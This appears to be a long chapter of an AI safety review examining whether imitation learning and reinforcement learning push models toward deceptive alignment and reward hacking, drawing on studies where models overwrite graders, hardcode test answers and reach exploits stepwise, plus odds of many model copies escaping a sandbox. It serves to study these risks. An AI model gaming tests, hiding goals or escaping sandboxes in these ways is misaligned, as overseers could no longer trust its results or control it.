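The loss depends only on the probabilities that a network outputs on the training text, not on how it computes them. Several writers on AI risk have argued that part of the computation could be an agent, a subroutine that chooses actions to further some goal and could use the network's outputs to do so. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) replies to six arguments that imitation could lead to human extinction, most of which involve such a subroutine. Three of the arguments appear below as Cohen and Hutter restate them, in numbered premises, and the original writers might object to the wording.

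In his Attention Director argument (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. He argues that whatever makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal. Control over humanity makes most goals easier to achieve, so the decision-maker will recognise this and seek control. Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. The decision-maker needs some model of what its choices do. A model in which they affect only the current computation fits all its past experience, because a computer normally has no visible effect on the outside world until the computation finishes. A model in which the choices also affect events on Earth needs extra rules to connect them to a physical machine, so a preference for simple explanations favours the first model.

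This reply works well for pretraining on fixed text, because nothing that happens after a prediction affects its accuracy. But the accuracy of the market forecast depends on what traders do after reading it. If developers selected models for the accuracy of such forecasts, a subroutine that modelled the traders' reactions would have an advantage.

The Rational Subroutine argument, from a 2023 post by Yudkowsky, starts from the premise that a network that can simulate a person working out how to achieve an end must contain a part that can do that reasoning. The conclusion is that this part will find that control over humans serves its ends, and will take control. Cohen and Hutter reject the conclusion because it confuses computing a plan with carrying it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal and a list of available actions with their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan for manufacturing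 computers includes sending emails, no computers appear until something sends the emails, and the prediction task includes no step that sends them. They add that imitating people requires only the somewhat lazy planning that people do.

The reply refutes the argument as stated, but it applies only to a predictor whose outputs nobody executes. In the tool-using environments described earlier, software runs the commands the model writes, which supplies the step the argument was missing. The danger then depends on what plans the model can write.

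The Deceptive Alignment argument adapts a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in that paper involve reinforcement learning, and that it claims only that deceptive alignment might occur. In the version of the argument that applies to imitation, a subagent inside the network believes that it is in training, that poor predictions would change its parameters, and that its outputs will later affect the world. It therefore predicts well during training and pursues its own goal after deployment.

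Cohen and Hutter reject two premises of this argument. The first is that the subagent's beliefs would emerge naturally. Training selects for whatever improves predictions, and a subagent can improve them without representing a world that continues after the next parameter update. The second is that good predictions would protect the subagent's parameters. The network must contain some part that works out what a human would write, and the subagent's only useful contribution during training is to approve that part's output. Always answering "yes" would work equally well, so they expect updates to degrade the subagent or put its parameters to better use.

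This reply is less secure than the other two. Accurate prediction may not require beliefs about training, but a good model of internet text would represent a lot about how developers train and deploy models, because people write about it. It is unclear whether any part of the network would apply that knowledge to its own outputs. The second point also has a gap, because the average gradient at a minimum of the loss is zero whatever the network contains, so a subagent would not need to control it. Noise in individual updates or competition for parameters could still degrade the subagent, but neither is certain to. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture, since shared parameters could let the subagent overlap with the part that imitates. The two points make deceptive alignment in a pure predictor look less likely but don't rule it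 out.

Published criticism of these three replies seems scarce. Grilo (2024) posted a link to a preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, where commenters mostly discussed whether people have failed to take control of humanity because they chose not to or because they couldn't. That question is relevant to Cohen and Hutter's separate argument from human limits. Bengio and colleagues also think prediction need not involve agency, but Cohen is one of their co-authors, so their paper is not independent support. Hubinger's agreement counts for more, given his part in the 2019 paper. In 2023, he and his colleagues wrote that predictive models are the easiest case they know of for getting a model's internal aims to match its training objective, though they still listed a deceptive agent among the things a language model might turn out to be.

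### Which loopholes belong to the loss

With fixed text and enough of it, log loss leaves a model nothing to game. A finite sample allows memorisation, which a test on held-back text can reveal. The other loopholes lie in the data or in how people use the model:

- The data may contain false claims, hardcoded tests or planted pages, or may mention a fact too rarely for a model to learn it.
- Use creates problems if people take one sampled answer as certain, act on forecasts that affect their own accuracy, or let software carry out the model's plans.

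Hidden subroutines fit neither group. Whether they appear depends on which of many equally accurate networks training finds, and measuring the loss cannot tell those networks apart.

We can't conclude that a training run puts little pressure on its safeguards just because it uses a log-loss objective. Fine-tuning on filtered samples uses the same loss, and a filter based on user ratings can favour flattery or confident guesses.

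## Estimating how capable an adversary imitation can produce

A model that fits human text perfectly produces each kind of output as often as people do, so it should attack safeguards about as often, and about as well, as the people who wrote the text. Cohen and Hutter apply this reasoning to the worst case, in which a model takes total control over humanity and then lets everyone die. No human has ever gained such control, and anyone who did would almost certainly not accept human extinction. A model that did both would be imitating people very poorly, so an advanced imitator very probably wouldn't.

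In everyday behaviour, an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas reinforcement learning may produce creative and harmful ways to get reward.

The arguments rely on two limits, people's ability and people's inclinations. Nobody has taken over the world, perhaps mostly because nobody could. If a model had human inclinations and more than human ability, we could infer little about it from the record of human failure, though most people's unwillingness to see humanity die would still be relevant. Neither limit does much to protect an ordinary safeguard such as a test suite, because programmers know how to hardcode test answers and some of them do it.

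Cohen and Hutter also discuss two ways an imitator might become more capable than its demonstrators. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that a model might learn the rule "achieve this goal as well as possible" because it is often simpler than "achieve it as a person would". They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a rule under which people act optimally in a few contexts and like people everywhere else is more complicated than one under which they always act like people. In the second case, from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a model starts to treat its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would at best describe the takeover in outline.

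The answer to Branwen works because no writer can supply the details. But a story about a programmer who cheats on a coding test can include code that actually passes the test.

### When predicting takes more skill than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that learning from human text doesn't necessarily limit a model to human intelligence, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. People who expect a ceiling often reason that a model can't become smarter than the people who wrote its training text.

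Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, with the smaller factor first. The writer can pick 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. The model sees 10,403 first and has to predict 101. If it can't factor the number, it has to spread its probability over the 26 primes up to the square root, which gives a loss of about 4.7 bits. A model that can factor the number has zero loss on this prediction. Training therefore rewards the model for learning to factor, even though the writer only had to multiply.

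Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. A model has to predict the results section of a scientific paper without running the experiment that the researchers ran. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Even mistakes can be hard to predict, because foreseeing which error a person will make takes more skill than making it.

Several commenters accepted that lowering the loss can require more than human ability, but disputed how much this implies about real models. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared the task to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no special skill. Jan Kulveit pointed out that a network has limited resources and may not use them on the hardest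 predictions. Often the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors is to reproduce the process that causes them, which makes the model more like the person.

Christiano also suggested a test of where a model's ability comes from. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. To the extent that the second method works better, the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps. He thought that each method was better in some respects, and that copied reasoning was more useful for most economically relevant tasks.

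Yudkowsky's argument is more about what a model could do than what it does by default. A model that can predict a programmer's mistake will write that mistake when someone samples from it. Its extra skill doesn't show in ordinary use, but later training might draw on it. The human ceiling is therefore a better guide to how a base model usually behaves than to the abilities that reinforcement learning starts from.

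### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

The commenter titotal, replying to Yudkowsky, expected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn human chess and lose badly to Stockfish, a chess engine built to win. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a small version of this experiment in *Transcendence* and found that an imitator can beat every player it learned from.

Their theory begins with a proof of the ceiling. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

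The proof assumes that people sample from the model's unaltered probabilities. In practice they often lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely outputs. Near zero, the model almost always gives its likeliest output. Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise blunders, with the blunders split evenly among six moves. The imitator gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 10%. At normal temperature it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but near zero it almost always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players in which the most common move wins. If all the blunders were the same move, that move would have 60% of the probability and the imitator would almost always play it instead.

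Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on text records of games from the chess site Lichess. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three difficulty settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

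The team attributes that failure to a lack of variety. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the training games varied less as the rating cap rose, so there may have been fewer individual errors for a vote to remove. This pattern fits the theory, but the comparison covers only three rating caps.

A few positions accounted for much of the improvement. Near-zero temperature raised the weakest-trained model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The model still wasn't good at chess. Stockfish estimated the model's average chance of winning at about 40% against the easiest Stockfish setting in the experiment. The model played far better than its teachers, but the result is consistent with titotal's expectation that an engine would crush it. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results show that errors can be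 removed, and offer no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

Removing errors could still matter for a safeguard, because an imitator might then carry out a known attack more reliably than the people who described it. A ten-step attack succeeds 11% of the time if each step works 80% of the time, and 60% if each step works 95% of the time. Low temperature also makes rare behaviour rarer, so a hack that appears in 0.1% of answers to an ordinary prompt would nearly vanish. But if a prompt makes cheating the most likely continuation, low temperature would make cheating more common.

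### Pooled knowledge and parallel copies

The proof also assumed that every expert answers every kind of question, but people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a doctor gets 90% of medical questions right and 10% of legal ones, and a lawyer has the opposite scores. Each would score 50% on an exam split equally between the two fields. If both experts had answered every question in the training data, a perfect imitator would also score 50% at normal temperature. But if each had written only about their own field, the imitator would score 90% at the same temperature.

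An attack on a safeguard may likewise need knowledge that no single person has, such as how an obscure testing tool works and how the operating system beneath it works. A model trained on text by experts in both could know enough about each. It is less certain that the model would combine the two in a working attack, because that combination might not appear in any document. Zhang and colleagues say their theory would need different assumptions to cover composition or reasoning.

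Even if imitation limits the skill behind each attempt, it doesn't limit the number of attempts. A person with a one-in-a-thousand chance per try of getting past a sandbox would probably give up after a few tries. If a thousand copies of a model each made one independent attempt with the same chance, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. Real copies share their parameters and make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but it can still be much higher than for a person working alone. Picking the best of many samples also adds selection, even if the model was trained only by imitation.

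An imitator might also be worse than a person at learning. A human attacker can study a sandbox for weeks, learn from failed attempts and come up with ideas that aren't in any textbook. A model trained on finished text has copied much of what people learned, but it may not have copied how they learned it.

### Documents that discuss cheating without showing it

Human text contains a lot of discussion of cheating, including how AI models cheat. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright et al., 2025) tested whether such discussion is enough to change what a model does. The Anthropic team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of fictional documents, neither of which included a demonstration of a hack. One set (149.9 million tokens) described a Claude that always hacks its reward when it can, and the other (92.3 million tokens) described a Claude that never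 does.

The team continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cutting corners, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. The worked examples in the prompts were all honest. The largest model in the main series hacked 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after training on text saying that Claude hacks, and 3.5% after training on text saying that it doesn't. For a separate Haiku model, from Anthropic's range of smaller models, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. However, one model in the main series didn't hack more after the first set, and another didn't hack less after the second.

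These results weaken the claim that an imitator only does what its demonstrator would do, because no demonstrator in the documents or the prompts cheated. A likely explanation is that a statement about how Claude behaves is evidence about how a transcript of Claude will continue, and a good predictor uses that evidence. An imitator can then pick up behaviour from a description of the character it is about to play.

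More flagrant hacking stayed rare. Hu and colleagues also gave the Haiku models a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, then tested them on simple Python problems with a grader whose test function they could overwrite. The model trained on the pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set and 0.01% for the one trained on the anti-hacking documents. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. More realistic training afterwards reduced overwriting to zero or within error of zero, although some small effects on subtler behaviour remained.

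However, suppressing a behaviour may not remove its effect on later training. The team also fine-tuned the models until they showed very little reasoning about reward, then trained them in a toy reinforcement-learning environment that accepted hacks. All the models hacked more, but those that had earlier been trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the rest.

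The team calls this work preliminary and names the large volume of documents as a key limitation. It placed all of them at the end of pretraining, which makes their claims far more prominent than in ordinary web text. Some of the criteria for hacking were also loose, such as whether a description used pretentious language. Still, the overwriting result shows how text alone might teach a model a hack for reinforcement learning to select, even if the model uses it too rarely to matter in ordinary use.

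### A few hacks among thousands of examples

Actual demonstrations can have much larger effects once reinforcement learning follows. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures this precisely in an environment where the model has to combine a list of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, another holds the test, and the model can edit both. Training rewards the model if the test passes, while a separate check compares the answer with the original problem. An output that passes the test but fails the separate check counts as a hack.

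The team collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Without being asked to cheat, o4-mini sometimes edited the test or made it always return "true" when it couldn't find a solution. The team then kept only the solutions that passed the test, which is a common filter. This left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were hacks. The filter didn't remove successful hacks because they all passed the test.

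Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went through reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on these examples. The others got better at the real task. The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Their hacking rates were still near zero when it began, but several models started exploiting the test within 100 steps. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96.3% when it always gave its most likely output, and 85.0% at a temperature of 1.

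A control run makes it fairly clear that the hacks in the examples caused this. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

As described earlier, each round of selection multiplies the odds of a hack by the ratio of acceptance rates, which roughly shows how 1.2% could grow so much. If overriding the test always works and honest attempts pass 78% of the time, the odds of a hack rise by about 28% per round, enough to take the share of hacks from 1.2% to 96% in about 30 rounds. Early in training, honest attempts probably passed less often than 78% of the time, which would make the increase faster.

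Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, however, hardly hacked at all even after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. To see whether small models needed more exposure, the team fine-tuned three of them on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Hacking generally emerged sooner with more contamination. Llama 3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% with all three mixtures, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture and around 50% with the others. Estimating a hacking rate therefore requires knowing the model as well as the contamination rate.

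Fine-tuning may also teach a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always overrode the test, as some of o4-mini's examples had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed models up to three test cases and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, it rose from 4% to 41%. Cheating here usually meant hardcoding the visible answers rather than overriding the test. These figures are less exact than those from the number puzzles because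 another language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

### When models write the training text

The human ceiling applies only when the demonstrators are human, and *Countdown-Code* used solutions from o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. The 1.2% therefore measures how often o4-mini cheated on these puzzles and passed, not how often a person would have. Fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions is distillation, which can pass on habits that the teacher model learned through reinforcement learning.

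The same applies to ability. AlphaGo played moves that no human had demonstrated, and a model trained on records of its games could copy them without doing any search. Imitation would still tie the model's ability to that of its demonstrators, but the demonstrators could be superhuman. The claim "no human has ever done this" would have to become "nothing that wrote the training text has ever done this", which is much harder to check and may be false.

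Mixing model-written text with a large amount of human text doesn't necessarily dilute the problem. Suppose models wrote 10% of the code in a training set and hacked in 1.2% of it, while people never hacked. The overall hack rate would be 0.12%. But a good predictor uses context. Models may have written nearly all the code in records of coding agents at work, so the best prediction there would be a hack rate close to 1.2%. Developers use coding models in this kind of context, so the average over the whole training set would understate the relevant rate by about a factor of ten.

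A 2024 review posted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* described the abilities of a model trained only on human text as an academic question, because developers already used synthetic data, RLHF and other methods. The question is still somewhat useful because the human ceiling gives a baseline for judging how much model-written text adds, though that baseline applies to fewer and fewer real training runs.

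Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators can safely treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term. Regulators would have to base that treatment on who or what wrote the training text, not only on the use of an imitation loss.

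## Judging whether reinforcement learning can find exploits the base model never samples

A language model gives some probability to every text short enough for it to write, so it is hard to say that a base model would never produce a particular exploit. This matters because reinforcement learning strengthens what appears in its rollouts, and a developer might hope that an exploit is out of reach if the base model never produces it. The probability is always above zero because the last step in computing token probabilities is a softmax, which gives each token a probability proportional to e^z, where z is the token's score, and e^z is always positive.

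Whether reinforcement learning can find an exploit depends in practice on how likely the exploit is to turn up during a run. A model's sampling support is the set of outputs it produces often enough to appear within a realistic number of samples. If an exploit has probability p in each rollout, it appears at least once in N rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues used 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or 76,800 rollouts after 75 steps and 460,800 after 450. The table compares these budgets with R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts.

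| Probability of the exploit per rollout | Chance of appearing in 76,800 rollouts | In 460,800 | In 5.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 1 in a million | 7% | 37% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 54% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The shortest run will probably never sample an exploit with a probability of one in a million, while the longest almost certainly will, even if both start from the same base model. This calculation assumes that the probability, p, stays fixed, but the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a model is largely about how p changes during training.

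### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

Researchers usually study that dispute with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem the model solves with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model nearly always solves only the first, so its pass@256 is about 51%.

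Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama 3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions trained with RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing up to 128 answers per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning tests gave similar results.

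On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current RLVR can do, but their own training runs look more like a gradual narrowing of what the model can solve than a limit present from the start. After 150 steps with each of six algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On held-out problems from a harder set, three were slightly ahead and three were behind. The losses became clearer with more training. Under GRPO, pass@256 on the harder set fell from 69.1%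 in the base model to 68.3% after 150 steps and 63.9% after 450.

They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token. The answers had low perplexity, which they take as evidence that the base model could have written them. But the test covered only two AIME problems, and an average can hide one very unlikely step. In a 1,000-token answer, a one-in-a-million choice at a single token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. An exploit might depend on one such choice, such as an unusual command.

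The sampling settings also hide rare behaviour. For evaluation, Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each position. A token with a probability of one in a thousand at temperature 1 would drop to roughly one in 100,000 at 0.6, and the cutoff would normally remove it. They sampled at temperature 1 during training, so an exploit could be missing from a pass@k test at any k and still appear in training.

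### Lucky guesses and longer training

A base model that makes hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an answer only if a second language model also judged its reasoning correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024 when reasoning was also checked. Its lead was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes physics problems and free-form answers that the training data did not cover.

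Luck doesn't explain all of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter models solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. These numbers are too small to settle the matter. Guessing is much less of a problem in Wen and colleagues' programming results, because a program has to pass tests. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR had a higher pass@k than its starting model on most versions of the benchmark. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it wasn't an ordinary base model.

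The ordinary measure is more relevant for judging pressure on a safeguard, because lucky guesses and exploits both earn reward.

Another reply is that the runs were too short. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) studied prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one domain and stopped before real exploration could begin. The team reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also a loss in pass@k. Longer training alone is probably not enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same roughly 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

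### New solutions that later training loses

Chen and colleagues explain the fall by looking at which problems lead to updates to the model. Their training drew eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and 256 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can make the model solve it more reliably but can hardly raise pass@256 for it. The same training can still make other solutions rarer, including solutions to other problems.

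They tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight of its current answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. This is good evidence that the choice of which problems to update on causes much of the narrowing, although they ran each method only once.

The base model may have been able to solve these problems. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has about a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. The set of problems also changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trains on a fixed set of problems it could never solve.

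This method also gave each failure a negative weight, whereas ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, another 9.9% of the time, and an exploit 0.1% of the time. If training halves the first answer's probability relative to the other two, the exploit's probability rises to about 0.18%, because the three must still add up to one. An update can therefore make an output more likely even though no rollout contained it, but it can't target that output, because the freed probability is spread across everything else the model might do.

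To see whether ordinary training also produced new solutions, Chen and colleagues followed 265 held-out problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once. By the twentieth pass, it could solve only 38 of the 265 in 256 attempts. It had also lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, which shows that the total number of solvable problems can fall even when a model gains new ones.

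Some of those gains are probably noise. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had only one correct answer in 256 samples. A single success across two sets of 256 samples is equally likely to fall in either set if the problem's success rate hasn't changed. With five successes in total and an unchanged rate, all five would fall in the later set only about 3% of the time, but only three of the 70 problems had that many. This is reasonable evidence of some new ability, but 70 is too high a count.

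Chen and colleagues used their explanation to design a training method that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks, it stayed within half a percentage point of the base model. Developers want this kind of method because it finds rare correct answers, but if the verifier also accepts exploits, it should help the model keep finding those too.

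### Evidence that training mostly amplifies

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved copies of models during reinforcement learning and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. In their main example, the line explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights. The fit was much weaker for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. The log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts also moved in nearly straight lines, and the pattern held across 13 settings with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

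They conclude that later training mostly amplifies directions set early on. In their mathematical account, GRPO's update likewise stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the answers that succeeded at the start, as long as the model stays close enough to its starting point. They also argue that the noisy reward favours frequent patterns over rare ones. Both arguments are reasons to think a run is less likely to suddenly discover something unrelated to the base model's successes.

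Neither argument rules out a large change in a rare behaviour. The measurements are of log-probabilities, and when a log-probability rises in a straight line, the probability itself grows exponentially. An output that becomes 2.3% more likely at each step, for example, goes from one in a million to one in a thousand in about 300 steps. The texts used to track the outputs also came from the base model, so they show how existing behaviour changed but may miss behaviour that appeared later.

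Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in how a model represents mistakes. They used 13 copies of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in its RLVR training. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.798 and 0.840 for the main type of error, with no clear trend over training. The same method could distinguish early copies from late ones at the final answer, so it could detect some effects of training.

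Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changes which answers the model gives without changing its underlying reasoning. Their sampling results fit that conclusion less well, since pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues' account would predict a fall. But the rise amounts to about three more of the 128 problems solved, and the earliest copy of the model had already been through 200 training steps. The study gives decent evidence that one representation stayed stable in a small model doing school arithmetic, but a model could learn a new sequence of actions without getting better at noticing arithmetic errors.

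### Reaching an exploit in steps

Amplifying existing behaviour can be enough to lead a model to exploits the base model would almost never sample. Suppose an exploit needs two independent steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The whole exploit then has a probability of one in a million, and only a 7% chance of appearing in 76,800 rollouts, while the first step would appear about 77 times. If that step earns reward and becomes routine, the exploit's probability rises to about one in a thousand, and it would appear about 77 times in another 76,800 rollouts.

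In the working-days task, the first step might be opening the test file. Training might reinforce this without rewarding any cheating, because the file could help an honest attempt by showing the date format the function should accept. The second step would be copying the expected numbers into the code. Once most rollouts open the test file, the model only has to copy the numbers to complete the exploit.

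The calculation depends on the first step earning reward. If opening the file uses up time and doesn't help, training won't make the model do it more often, and the model has to produce the whole exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. If the first step does earn reward, even a rise to 10% increases the exploit's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, which makes it almost certain to appear in another 76,800 rollouts.

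Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, tested this idea on legitimate problem-solving. They invented four systems of symbolic arithmetic, including one based on a simplified Enigma machine, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions that needed two to five operations. In their example, raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate of a five-step chain from 0.24% to about 17%.

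The experiment tracked test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least 12.5% of the time, and their average success rate on those newly solved problems was about 60%. No training problem had required a chain of operations, so training could not have rewarded complete solutions to the longer problems.

The original failures don't prove that success was impossible, because zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on definition, since the models got better at operations they could already sometimes do. The distinction makes little difference for a safeguard, because an attack that almost never worked before training could work often afterwards, even if training never sampled it.

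Training on component skills made some Llama and Gemma models worse at operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models declined less. Training could similarly make a model worse at a component of an exploit, particularly if that component is rarely useful for honest work.

### What prompts and environments add

The probability of an exploit also depends on the prompt. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) made training explore more widely by adding short hints, such as the name of a theorem, to some prompts, without checking whether the hints were useful. An output with probability p takes 1/p rollouts to appear on average, so a hint that raises p from one in 10,000 to one in 100 cuts the average from 10,000 rollouts to 100. An extra term in the training objective then taught the model to use what it had found even when no hint was present.

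With eight rollouts per problem, this method reached an average accuracy of 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO needed 32 rollouts to reach 48.7%, and its accuracy fell to 45.1% with 64. More sampling can find rarer solutions, but it doesn't guarantee a better model. A task description can accidentally act as a hint. If it mentions where the tests are, the model may be fairly likely to sample an exploit whose probability looked negligible under a generic prompt.

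An environment can supply far more information than a hint can. Suppose a coding exploit requires the name of a hidden file, which is eight random lower-case letters. A model guessing the name would succeed about once in 200 billion attempts. If the model can list the directory, the name appears in its context and is easy to copy. The exploit's probability is then the chance that the model lists the directory multiplied by the chance that it then uses the file, and neither has to be small. In the early *Maco-RL* experiments described above, the model found official fixes in version histories in much the same way, so it didn't need to be able to write them itself.

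A rollout with many turns also gives the model many chances to make a useful mistake or discovery. If the chance is one in a thousand at each turn, a 50-turn rollout will contain one about 5% of the time. Error messages can raise the odds further, because the model can use them to work out what to change. Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction over many turns could let models generate experience beyond the base model's usual outputs, but their experiments did not test this. Their upper bound is therefore weak evidence about agents that can explore a computer.

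### From mathematics problems to exploits

The mathematics results that carry over best to exploits are those about the mechanics of sampling. Rare outputs take many rollouts to appear, rewarded steps become common, and chains of steps become more reliable as each step improves. These mechanics are the same whether the verifier accepts a proof or code that passes only because the model deleted a test.

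But a pass@k benchmark treats each problem separately, while one exploit can work on thousands of tasks. Chen and colleagues made 20 passes over about 7,500 problems and sampled eight answers per problem each time, or 160 attempts per problem and about 1.2 million in all. If a solution works on only one problem and has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, it has a 1.6% chance of appearing during such a run. An exploit with the same probability on every problem would appear about 120 times. Training on one success could also spread the exploit to other problems, as described earlier. Pass@k on mathematics can therefore badly underestimate how easily a run finds a general exploit.

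There may also be many exploits. If a test environment has 100 distinct flaws and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of using each, its chance of using at least one is about one in 10,000, and fixing one flaw may barely change that total. A mathematics problem can have many valid solutions too, but they all have to reach the correct answer, while an exploit only has to make the verifier accept the output.

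Some of the differences make the safeguard more likely to work. Pretraining text contains a lot of worked mathematics, but a private grader may have flaws that nobody has written about. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found could also remove rare exploits if honest solutions succeed first.

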